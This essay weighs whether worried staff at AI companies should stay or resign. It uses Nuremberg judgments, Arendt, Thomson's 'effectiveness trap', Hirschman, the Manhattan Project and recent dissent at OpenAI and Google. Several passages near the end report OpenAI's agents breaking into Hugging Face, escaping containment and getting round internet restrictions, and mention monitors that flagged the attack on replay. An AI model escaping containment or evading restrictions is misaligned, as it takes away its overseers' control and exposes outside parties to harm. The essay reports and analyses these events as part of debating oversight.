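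United States Military Tribunals' *Judgment in Ministries Case* held that a defendant could be convicted of aggressive war only if he actually knew the war was aggressive, not if he merely suspected it. The judges required this partly because soldiers can't be expected to investigate their government's reasons before defending their country. The rule protected officials less, because the court could infer their knowledge from the reports they received, as it did with Weizsäcker.

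The power to prevent a crime mattered only when someone was charged with failing to stop it or letting it continue. Drosihn was not responsible for sales he couldn't control. But the court convicted Weizsäcker for the answer he gave, even though he could not have controlled Hitler either. Gardner draws much the same distinction between contributing to a wrong and failing to prevent one.

Finally, the judges gave defendants credit for harm they had prevented, but not for harm they only hoped to prevent. Sievers and Weizsäcker got no credit for their hopes. Neurath got a lighter sentence because prisoners went free, and the asylum doctors could escape punishment because patients survived. It also mattered whether a defendant could have helped without committing crimes. Neurath could have helped the arrested Czechs without committing any of his, so helping them could not justify those crimes.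 The doctors had a stronger case for escaping punishment because they could save some patients only by cooperating over the others.

None of these courts held that officials always had a duty to resign, or that resigning erased responsibility for what they had already done. The courts did consider when officials stopped serving. Neurath's refusal to serve alongside Heydrich counted in his favor, but Schlegelberger resigned after the laws and decrees for which he was convicted.

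### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

The judges in the Ministries Case wrote that it would be unjust to hold the defendants to standards that did not apply equally to officials of the Allied countries and all other nations. People in less terrible situations have also recognised the problem. In *Response*, Newland (2021), a lawyer who worked at the US Justice Department during the first two years of the Trump administration, wrote that Luban's article captured the difficulty she and her colleagues had faced in deciding whether to stay. She was not comparing the administration's crimes with those of the Nazis, and nobody should compare an AI researcher with Schlegelberger in that way either. The tests may still apply to AI researchers despite the difference in the degree of guilt.

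The largest difference is that the Nazis intended to kill their victims and did so. No AI company wants a catastrophe, and there may never be one. Sievers knew the experiments would kill people, whereas a pretraining researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI believes her work might. She shares no murderous purpose, and under the rule that suspicion is not enough, she would not be guilty of knowingly helping to cause a catastrophe.

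But she does know about the risk. If the main wrong is exposing people to a one in ten chance of death without their consent, she knows about that wrong even if she doesn't know whether anyone will die. The rule about suspicion also works poorly as a moral excuse for her, because it was meant to protect people who could not be expected to investigate. An insider has usually investigated already, and she gives her conclusions as her reason for staying.

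Schacht is a better comparison than Sievers for someone who works on making models more capable. He built up a dangerous power that other people later used, and building it was not itself a crime. His acquittal depended on doubt about whether he knew what it was for. That would be some comfort to a researcher who thinks the technology is safe, but much less to one who has publicly said it could kill everyone.

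Because the harm is a risk, the insider can also answer the court's objection to weighing future hopes against actual crimes. Weizsäcker weighed a hoped-for benefit against deportations that were certain to kill people. The insider may be weighing one uncertain effect against another, which is more reasonable. She may also escape a complaint that the asylum doctors could not. They had to decide which patients would die, so a patient on the list could say that the doctor had sacrificed him for someone else. An insider who really lowers the risk of extinction lowers it for everybody.

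The uncertainty weakens her defence too, because the courts gave credit only for people who had actually been saved, and she can't name any.

The work at AI companies is also legal. Legality under German law did not protect the defendants at Nuremberg. In the Justice Case excerpts reproduced by Famous Trials, the judges state that Hitler's decrees could not shield anyone who broke international law. Training a powerful model is not yet an international crime, a difference that matters a great deal in court but less morally. Tesch's trade in pesticide was legitimate until he supplied it to people he knew were using it for murder. Still, a democratic government could forbid the work at AI companies and has chosen not to. Employees may give that choice some weight even when they think it is mistaken, though they should give it less if their companies have worked to produce it.

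An insider at an AI company can resign without fearing arrest, so she cannot plead coercion if she stays. The officials on trial differed from her less than it first seems, because they too could often leave. Hitler gave Schlegelberger a present when he left. Lothar Kreyssig, a county court judge, issued injunctions against the killing of asylum patients, tried to have those responsible prosecuted and refused to back down. He was forced out of his post but survived. An article in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, gives the harsher example of Martin Gauger, a prosecutor who refused to swear an oath to Hitler and died in custody in 1941. He lost his job over the oath in 1934, but the Nazis imprisoned him only years later, after he had also refused military service.

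The court's distinction between "no" and "no objection" applies with more force to an insider at an AI company, because she risks far less than those officials did. Suppose the company asks a safety researcher whether a model is ready for release. She believes it is not, but she approves it because the managers have already decided and she wants them to keep asking her. She has committed no crime, and what she approved is nothing like a deportation. But her reasoning is the same as Weizsäcker's, and the tribunal's answer fits it well. Her job was to give an honest opinion, so she is responsible for the false one whether or not a true one would have changed the decision. If she objects and the company releases the model anyway, she can't be blamed for her advice, although she may still share responsibility for helping to build the model.

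A technician like Drosihn has a different defence. An engineer who maintains a company's payroll software, and has no say over what it trains or releases, can truthfully say that he could not have prevented a dangerous release. Lacking a vote on the release does not by itself give a pretraining researcher this defence, because she helped to make the model, whereas Drosihn neither made the gas nor sold it to Auschwitz.

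Schlegelberger's case is most instructive about the companies themselves. He feared that a more ruthless organisation would take over, and to prevent this he had his ministry do more and more of what that organisation would have done. A company that races because its rivals are less careful faces the same temptation, since each concession to speed seems less harmful than falling behind. The outcome need not be the same, because Anthropic's competitors are not Himmler's police and a careful company may make safer systems than they would, whereas Schlegelberger's courts offered their victims very little safety. But the company has to be able to say what it is still doing differently. An employee who stays because her company is the better one needs to check this from time to time, because the company could remain in the lead after the difference that justified her staying had disappeared.

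## Why influence from inside is hard to judge

An employee judging whether her own presence still does any good has reasons to want a flattering answer, including her pay and shares. But officials and scientists who had no shares to lose have also misjudged their influence.

Hannah Arendt's 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (reprinted in The Montréal Review, 2023) discusses officials who defended serving the Nazi regime as the lesser evil. They often added that people who withdrew had thought only of their own souls. Arendt answered that those who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil."

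Arendt gave the persecution of the Jews as her example. The regime proceeded by small steps, and people accepted each new measure because they thought refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. Someone who reasons like this compares each measure with the harsher one he fears next and stops comparing it with where he started. He can find every step defensible and still end up accepting what he would have refused at the outset. Arendt thought that totalitarian governments deliberately use this reasoning to accustom their officials to evil. But it can happen without anyone planning it, because each step only has to look a little worse than the last.

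Arendt also noted that most of the people who said after the war that they had stayed in office to prevent worse had not conspired against Hitler's government. Conspirators had a good political reason to stay, because a totalitarian government can fall only to a coup from within or to defeat in war. But most of those who made the argument were civil servants whose expertise had kept the government running and then did the same for its successor. She thought it misleading to say that such people obeyed, because a leader can do nothing without help, and an adult who "obeys" him is supporting him.

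Arendt asked her readers to imagine what would happen to a dictatorship if enough people withdrew their support. She thought the few who refused to take part did so because they could not have lived with themselves as murderers. She did not claim that they had expected to change the world for the better.

The obvious objection to withdrawing is that an official's clear conscience does not help a family on a deportation list. In September 1943, Georg Duckwitz, a Nazi Party member who handled shipping at the German legation in Copenhagen, warned Danish politicians that the Germans would start arresting Jews within days. Danes hid their Jewish neighbours and ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden, and the Germans caught fewer than 500. If Duckwitz had withdrawn from public life when Arendt's nonparticipants did, the warning might have come too late or not at all.

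*Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark 2022) applies three of David Luban's terms to officials in the first Trump administration. Desk perpetrators do wrong through paperwork, desk mitigators use their office to lessen the wrong, and "operational maneuvering room" is the freedom to act that their office leaves them. The third term is the most useful to someone deciding whether to stay. Duckwitz had room to act because he knew the right Danes and could reach them in time. An official who cares just as much but handles only pension records has very little room.

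Arendt said that most of her argument applied to totalitarian states, where anyone with a public role shares in the government's crimes. A company in a democracy is very different, so her case for withdrawing doesn't apply to it, though her observation about forgetting does. She also thought that powerlessness was a valid excuse for not trying to change the world, and that recognising one's own powerlessness takes good faith. On this view, the official who stays may be the one avoiding reality.

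### James Thomson and the effectiveness trap

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968) explained how decent people in a democratic government can come to overrate their influence. He had worked on East Asia policy from 1961 to 1966, first at the State Department and then on the National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave the article an award. He asked how able men with high ideals had taken the United States into a war he considered brutal and probably unwinnable, and what had become of the people who doubted it.

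Some of the people who knew most never took part in the decisions. Diplomats remembered that Senate committees had publicly attacked colleagues for their frank reports from China in the 1940s, and the ambassador in Saigon refused to approve candid cables about the South Vietnamese government. As the war became more sensitive, decisions moved up to overworked senior generalists. Energetic men whom Thomson calls "can-do guys" replaced the specialists, most of whom were pessimists.

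The doubters who remained were treated more warmly, in a process Thomson calls the domestication of dissenters. It suited both the doubters, who wanted to stay, and their colleagues, who wanted a clear conscience. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts, the others encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They periodically asked him to speak and he made his case, but the war kept escalating. Thomson assumes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he felt dignified and accepted when his White House boss called him his "favorite dove".

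When colleagues expect a researcher to object to a plan, they learn little about the plan from his objection. They learn more when a known enthusiast turns against it. The researcher is still invited to meetings and treated pleasantly, and most people judge their standing at work by these signs, so he may believe he has influence even when his advice changes nothing.

Ball later denied that he had been playing a part. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson called him a devil's advocate to hide from outsiders that a senior official really disagreed. On this account Ball was sincere, but the label was useful to the president. The United States had about 23,000 troops in Vietnam at the end of 1964, a few months after Ball wrote his first long memorandum against escalation, and more than 300,000 when he left in the autumn of 1966. Thomson allows that matters might have got worse faster without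 him. Because nobody can disprove this, anyone in Ball's position can easily take comfort in it.

Thomson describes an "effectiveness trap" that keeps people silent when they would otherwise object. An official's most important asset is his effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections, and the most damaging thing colleagues can whisper about him is that he is losing it. So he stays silent on today's issue to keep his influence for a later one, and when that one arrives he can reason the same way again. Thomson saw rich and famous men, whose place in history was secure, keep quiet for fear of losing their connection with power. The trap also discourages resignation, since anyone who leaves gives up any chance, however small, of preventing a few bad things.

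People do stop listening to an adviser who fights every decision, so it makes sense to save one's objections for an important one, provided one eventually raises them. But suppose an official keeps quiet about nine decisions, planning to object to the tenth. By then he has helped to carry out the first nine, and his objection may imply that several of them were mistakes. Thomson says that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, which grows with every related decision they join. The official may therefore have more influence by the tenth decision but be much less willing to use it.

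The White House also assigned doubters to public relations. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on it, drafting the president's replies to important critics and meeting with outraged Quakers, clergymen and housewives. His superiors thought a doubter would be good at soothing other doubters, and wanted him to keep these critics away from the policymakers. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An AI company that sends its most worried researcher to meet its critics may also be using her to soothe them and keep them away from decision-makers, even if she is sincere.

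Some opponents of escalation did affect the policy, with bad results. In late 1964 and early 1965, several State Department planners who opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending ground troops to the South instead, as a bargaining chip for a peace conference. Others, who dreaded another land war in Asia, favoured bombing as a way to force early negotiations. Both groups recommended what they thought was the lesser evil. By the end of 1965, the United States was bombing the North and sending ever more troops to the South, and no negotiations were in sight.

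Thomson admits to a good deal of wishful thinking. In January 1965 he told one of the administration's highest officials that he was worried about the proposed air strikes. The official told him not to worry because a neutralist government would take power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave before the strikes could begin. After the bombing started, Thomson and others kept going by telling themselves that there would surely be a peace conference within six months.

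All this is Thomson's own recollection, and he can't show that the doubters would have done better by fighting harder or resigning. But he gives specific examples and counts himself among the people who were fooled.

### When the threat of leaving helps

Thomson's doubters had persuaded themselves not to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why that weakened them in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which contrasts two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, leaving it ("exit") and objecting from within ("voice").

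One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. The state covered the railway's losses, so losing customers did not worry the managers much. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch to lorries, so the managers no longer heard from their loudest critics. An AI company that can easily raise money and hire replacements might respond in the same way to losing its most worried researchers.

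Hirschman thought that an easy exit makes people less willing to use voice, but that the possibility of exit makes voice more effective, because managers can safely ignore someone who could never leave. He therefore did not conclude that people should always stay and argue. Loyalty, in his sense, keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, before they have had time to persuade anybody, but it gives them bargaining power only if the managers believe that it has a limit.

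Drawing on Thomson's article, Hirschman saw that the official dissenter loses power because others can predict what he will say and discount it in advance. They can also predict that he will stay. A person in the effectiveness trap has already decided that leaving would waste her influence, so she cannot credibly threaten to leave, and her managers may well realize this before she does.

A threat to resign works only if the researcher's departure would also harm the organisation and the managers know what would prevent it. If she says she will resign if the company skips a particular test, they must choose between running the test and losing her, but if she says only that she is increasingly uncomfortable, they can sympathise without changing anything.

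A railway passenger can escape bad trains by switching to lorries, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and a researcher who leaves an AI company is still exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman thought that nobody can fully escape harms of this second kind by leaving, so the choice is between objecting from inside and objecting from outside. He also noticed that such harms can keep people from leaving, because the worse the organisation becomes, the more dangerous it seems to leave it to others. Someone who reasons this way will treat every deterioration as another reason to stay, so no evidence about the organisation could persuade her to leave.

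Still, he suggested that when a powerful state is on a dangerous course, the world may need a few enlightened officials who were too spineless to resign, so that somebody sensible is present when the worst crisis comes. This is a fair argument for staying, but it assumes that people who have given way for years will stand firm then. Thomson's account of how doubters acquire a stake in each decision is a good reason to think that many of them won't.

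### Resigning with and without a protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied what happened to American and British officials who resigned in the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government publicly, clearly and under his own name between six months before he left and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports their main figures.

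| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

In the United States, 11.8 per cent of protesters returned to government at any level, compared with 35.8 per cent of quiet resigners. The American figures for protesters could come from as few as 34 people, of whom four returned to government and only one to an equal or higher post.

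British ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament, where they can explain themselves and wait for another chance. American cabinet members have no seat in Congress to return to, as Thomson also pointed out. Weisband and Franck wanted to amend the Constitution so that presidents would have to choose their cabinets from members of Congress. Shapiro replied that nobody could both run a department of 100,000 employees and look after a congressional district of almost 500,000 people.

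The figures measure how much protest harmed the officials rather than what it achieved, but that harm affects whether Hirschman's threat is credible. If more than nine in ten officials who resign do so quietly, a president can expect an unhappy official to do the same, and has little reason to change a policy to prevent it.

Shapiro doubts that the figures show even how much protesting harmed officials' careers. A protester may have failed to return because his party lost an election or because he was sick of government, and a quiet resigner may have been tired of Washington. The definition can also mislead. It counts Thomas Jefferson as having left George Washington's cabinet quietly in 1793, although he had been urging James Madison to attack the government's policy in print and went on to lead the opposition party to victory. These are good reasons not to treat the whole gap between 20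 per cent and 3 per cent as a punishment for speaking out, but an American official considering a protest would still have noticed how rarely protesters came back.

Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for his courage in leaving President Truman's cabinet on moral grounds. Truman remembered him as a man who had regularly "resigned" from Franklin Roosevelt's cabinet when he didn't get his way. Truman was not a neutral witness, but if he was right, Ickes had threatened to resign so often that the threat no longer worked.

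Shapiro's best example of someone who did right by staying is Robert Bork. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, refused and left. Bork, the next in line, also opposed the firing, but he carried it out. He later testified that the White House's decision was final, and that he doubted any of the department's other senior officials would have stayed if he too had resigned. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both told him he should stay if he fired Cox. Bork kept the prosecution staff working and appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Nixon resigned the following August.

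Bork has a better lesser-evil defence than most people who use one, because he feared a specific and immediate harm and the investigation did survive. But a federal judge ruled in November 1973 that dismissing Cox had been illegal. Shapiro also credits the resignations of Richardson and Ruckelshaus with forcing Nixon to give up the White House tapes, getting a new prosecutor appointed and starting the impeachment inquiry. Bork could therefore do some good by staying partly because two other men had left so publicly. Someone in his position could easily take credit for the pressure their resignations created.

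Officials have resigned in protest more readily in recent years. Clark writes that more than a hundred people resigned on principle from the first Trump administration. Common Dreams reports that the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington documented dozens of public resignations in protest during Trump's second term and called the level "without known precedent". Resigning in protest may be easier now that so many others have done it, but each resignation may also get less attention, which would give a president less to fear from it.

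### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, allows a rare comparison because people who worked on the same weapon made different choices within a few months of each other. Many had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, which was their version of the race defence. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The project continued, now with Japan as the target.

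Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, left in December 1944. He had wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler, and once he learned that Hitler would not have one, he saw no reason to stay. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

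Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not delay the bomb, and it could not have set an example because nobody knew why he left. In Hirschman's terms, he used exit without voice. His influence came much later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found in 1957 so that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995. He might have become a campaigner even if he had stayed to the end, since several men who stayed did. His resignation certainly changed his own part in the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

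The physicist James Franck led a committee of seven at the project's laboratory in Chicago. He had joined the project on condition that he could give his opinion at the highest level before anyone used the bomb. In June 1945, the committee warned in a report that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy trust in America. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of international observers.

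Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Secretary of War Henry Stimson, so he left it with Stimson's office. A few days later, four senior scientists advising the government, including Los Alamos head J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb. Franck's condition had let him deliver his views to Stimson's office, but it did not oblige anyone to act on them.

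Leo Szilard, one of the committee's members, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibility before deciding. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the version of 17 July. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

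Szilard had good reason to think he could influence a president, because in 1939 he had drafted most of the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that first alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. But urging a government to build a weapon is different from asking it to hold back once it has one. The Chicago laboratory had also finished most of its work on the bomb by 1945, so its staff had little left to withhold. A researcher whose managers have always taken her advice on how to build a system should not assume they will listen when she advises against releasing it.

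Most of the project's scientists neither left nor protested, but not all of them agreed with the plan. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its staff in July 1945, only 15 per cent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The rest chose options ranging from a limited military demonstration in Japan to not using it at all. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues at Los Alamos had wanted to see whether the bomb worked before they discussed its use, and that others had feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led a research division there, said long afterwards that he could not understand why he had not left when Germany surrendered. The scientists who stayed silent finished the bomb, and their private doubts did not affect how the government used it.

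None of these choices prevented the bombings. The scientists had more success after the war, when secrecy no longer kept them from the public. Veterans of the project, many of them from Chicago, campaigned against a bill favoured by the War Department that could have left atomic energy largely under military control. The bill failed, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission. Similar people with much the same opinions had far more influence when they could address Congress and the newspapers than when they could only write to their superiors.

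### Signs of real influence

Franck was promised a hearing, and Ball got one repeatedly. Being consulted, praised or given a title is weak evidence of influence, because an organisation can do all three and still ignore the person's advice.

A reversed decision is much better evidence, provided there is a record of what the organisation meant to do beforehand. Such a record exists for Stimson's intervention in 1945. Groves wanted Kyoto on the list of targets for the atomic bomb, but Stimson, who knew the city's importance to Japanese culture, struck it off and kept it off when the planners tried again. His influence was real, but the planners then added Nagasaki to the list. Judging a claim of credit for a reversal therefore requires looking at what the organisation did instead.

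Another sign is that the organisation accepted a setback, such as a delay or lost revenue, because of the objection. Hearing Ball's objections took an occasional hour of Johnson's time. Even a real concession may be too small to matter. If Thomson had won his question mark, the pamphlet would have had a more honest title, but the bombing would have continued. A researcher who fears a catastrophe should compare what she has won with the decisions she thinks could cause one.

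The organisation may also accept a refusal and not give the task to someone else. Richardson and Ruckelshaus both refused to dismiss Cox, but Nixon had a third man do it within hours. During the Second World War, by contrast, Italian officers and diplomats in occupied southern France and Croatia refused to hand over Jews for deportation. The Germans complained repeatedly but did not force the issue until Italy surrendered in September 1943. The refusal protected thousands of people for as long as it lasted, because nobody else carried out the deportations.

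A defender of Ball could say that these signs miss influence that works by anticipation. If managers know that a researcher will object to a reckless plan, they may never propose it, leaving no decision to reverse. This surely happens, but it should leave some trace, such as a draft that changed before the meeting or a colleague from the other side who remembers dropping an idea because of her. If years go by without any such trace, it is more likely that her managers have got used to her objections and no longer change their plans because of them.

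Memory is poor evidence of an insider's influence, as the vague testimony of Weizsäcker's witnesses at Nuremberg showed. Before a decision, an insider can write down what she expects the company to do without her and what she is asking it to do instead, then compare both with what happens. If the company keeps doing what she expected, she has good evidence that she is not changing its decisions.

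## What dissent inside AI companies has achieved

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years, and outsiders could later check whether it had kept that promise. Every research team at the company wanted more computing power, so this was far more valuable to the safety researchers than a title or a chance to be heard.

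OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI said it was closing the team and moving its work into other groups. Leike wrote that his researchers had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing people who knew the team, that it never got close to the 20 per cent of computing power it had been promised. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left the company, two of them reportedly fired.

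OpenAI could easily neglect its promise because the promise set no yearly amounts. Until 2027, managers could say that the rest was still to come, and once they closed the team, nobody was left to claim it. A fixed quarterly amount would have exposed the shortfall while Leike still had researchers who could complain about it.

### Warnings that managers acted on too late

OpenAI staff also warned for years about security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who say some colleagues raised the problem before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff told senior managers and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some were left thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

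In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security. This was a real concession because it took those engineers off other work. But it came more than three years after the first warnings and a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Two employees had warned about the cause of that break-in as well. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats, based on New York Times reporting. Months before the attack, the employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

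In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. An attack is easier to catch when the monitors' designers already know what it looked like, so the figure probably overstates how effective the monitors are. Still, it suggests that what the two employees had asked for could have worked.

In both cases, acting on the warning would have slowed the company down, and managers acted only after something had gone wrong. The warnings may still have done some good, because people who have already described a fault can help repair it quickly, and a warning on record makes it much harder for executives to claim afterwards that they didn't know.

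### Delayed releases

An insider could show her influence most clearly by stopping or changing a release that managers wanted. Public examples are very hard to find. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months while it studied possible misuse, but its leaders had made that decision themselves.

Google offers a closer case. Around 2020, some of its engineers wanted to release a chatbot to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the chatbot fell short of company standards for safety and fairness. Two of the engineers left and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google released its own chatbot in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Internal standards had therefore delayed a release for about two years, until competition from ChatGPT made further delay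 too damaging to Google's business.

On at least one occasion, safety staff at OpenAI were themselves under pressure from the company. The Washington Post reported that they felt pushed to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week so that OpenAI could keep its May 2024 launch date, and that managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had cut no corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

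### Google staff and Project Maven

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, a contract under which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned.

Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, got much of what they wanted within two months. Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, so Google could easily give it up, although managers had hoped for much more to follow. In October 2018 the company also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up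 to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the new principles.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, so the protest changed the work of Google's staff more than it changed what the military did. Google's ban on weapons lasted from June 2018 until February 2025, when the company removed it from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments on national security.

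Google's staff had lost some of their power by 2024. In 2018 the company feared losing employees who could easily find work elsewhere, and no rival was threatening its main business. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Such protests were much weaker once Google was racing against competitors and had shown that it would fire protesters.

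### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The fastest successful staff action at an AI company took place at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Transformer, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

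The staff's threat to leave met both conditions that make exit useful in bargaining. The company could hardly have survived the loss, and the directors knew exactly what would prevent it. The staff would also have lost little by leaving, since another employer was ready to hire them. Their shares gave them a further reason to sign, because investors were about to buy stock from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

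The staff used this power against the board that was set up to supervise the company, which is a problem for anyone who expects staff to restrain a frontier AI company. Several of the people most worried about safety apparently did not sign the letter, including Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, though Leike called on the board to resign. The dispute was also about more than safety, so signing was not an endorsement of recklessness. But the letter showed that a workforce can overrule its directors in less than a week. No demand about safety has ever had comparable support inside the company or come with a threat to leave.

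### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

The largest staff statement on AI risk came out on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and passed 1,200 soon afterwards. The signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It argues that no company or country will slow down alone while its competitors carry on. Many reports described the letter as a call to slow AI down, which is more than it asked for. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the narrower request let people sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come, or on how bad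 the danger was.

That wording won signatures from people who run the companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter at once. This was easy, because the letter didn't ask the companies to do anything and its signers did not say what they would do if the government ignored them. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the request, thinks the number of signatures was important evidence of how worried the staff were. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, similarly said when he signed that the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An executive who privately favours a slowdown can propose one more safely once she knows that a thousand colleagues would support her.

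### Whether the letter caused the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the weeks after the letter, but the letter probably had little to do with it. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter appeared. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that when Altman suggested on the day of the letter that AI development might have to slow, he was talking about the models that had escaped.

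The timing and content of the pauses also suggest that OpenAI was responding to the break-ins rather than to the letter. In August, according to Axios, it stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September, another agent got round the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. At the end of October, the House Democrats were asking it to keep that pause until independent oversight was in place. Each time, the company stopped work that it could not contain, whereas following the letter would have meant building a way for all the companies to slow down together.

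The break-ins were sufficient to explain the pauses, and Altman was already treating them as the reason to slow down. The letter may plausibly have made it easier for the companies to stop, because much of their staff had just said that stopping may be necessary, and their chief executives did pick up the word "pacing" from the signers. But the letter should be judged mainly by whether Washington granted the signers' request. September's voluntary accord between President Trump and the companies falls far short of the tools they wanted.

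### People who left to start a rival

In 2021 Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, founded Anthropic with several colleagues after they disagreed with OpenAI about its direction. They wanted a company that took the dangers of AI more seriously, and leaving gave them control of one, which they were unlikely to have gained by arguing inside OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders influenced OpenAI after leaving it. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safety measures to the abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published their own frameworks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

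However, Anthropic's founders also took some of the best researchers in the field and built another company that trains the most capable models. Its competition now gives OpenAI's managers another reason to move quickly. Sutskever did something similar in 2024, when he founded Safe Superintelligence a month after leaving OpenAI. An ordinary researcher who resigns takes her skill out of the race, at least for a while, but a group that leaves to build safer AI can easily intensify the race. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's example outweighs the effect of its competition.

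### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly when it came close to AGI. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

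Vox published the terms in May 2024. Less than a week later, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and would release former employees from the promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. The change seems to have lasted. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026, they publicly criticised the company within days.

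This is the clearest victory by one person who left. Kokotajlo's demand was specific, documents proved that the clause existed, and he had shown he would give up money to keep his freedom to speak. OpenAI also gave up little by agreeing. It lost some control over what former staff said about it, but it did not have to train, test or release anything differently.

In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for more: an end to agreements that forbid criticism, an anonymous way to report risks to directors and regulators, and a promise not to punish staff who go public when everything else has failed (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). Legislators later included parts of these demands in whistleblower laws. OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 would show how far the company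 had accepted the demands.

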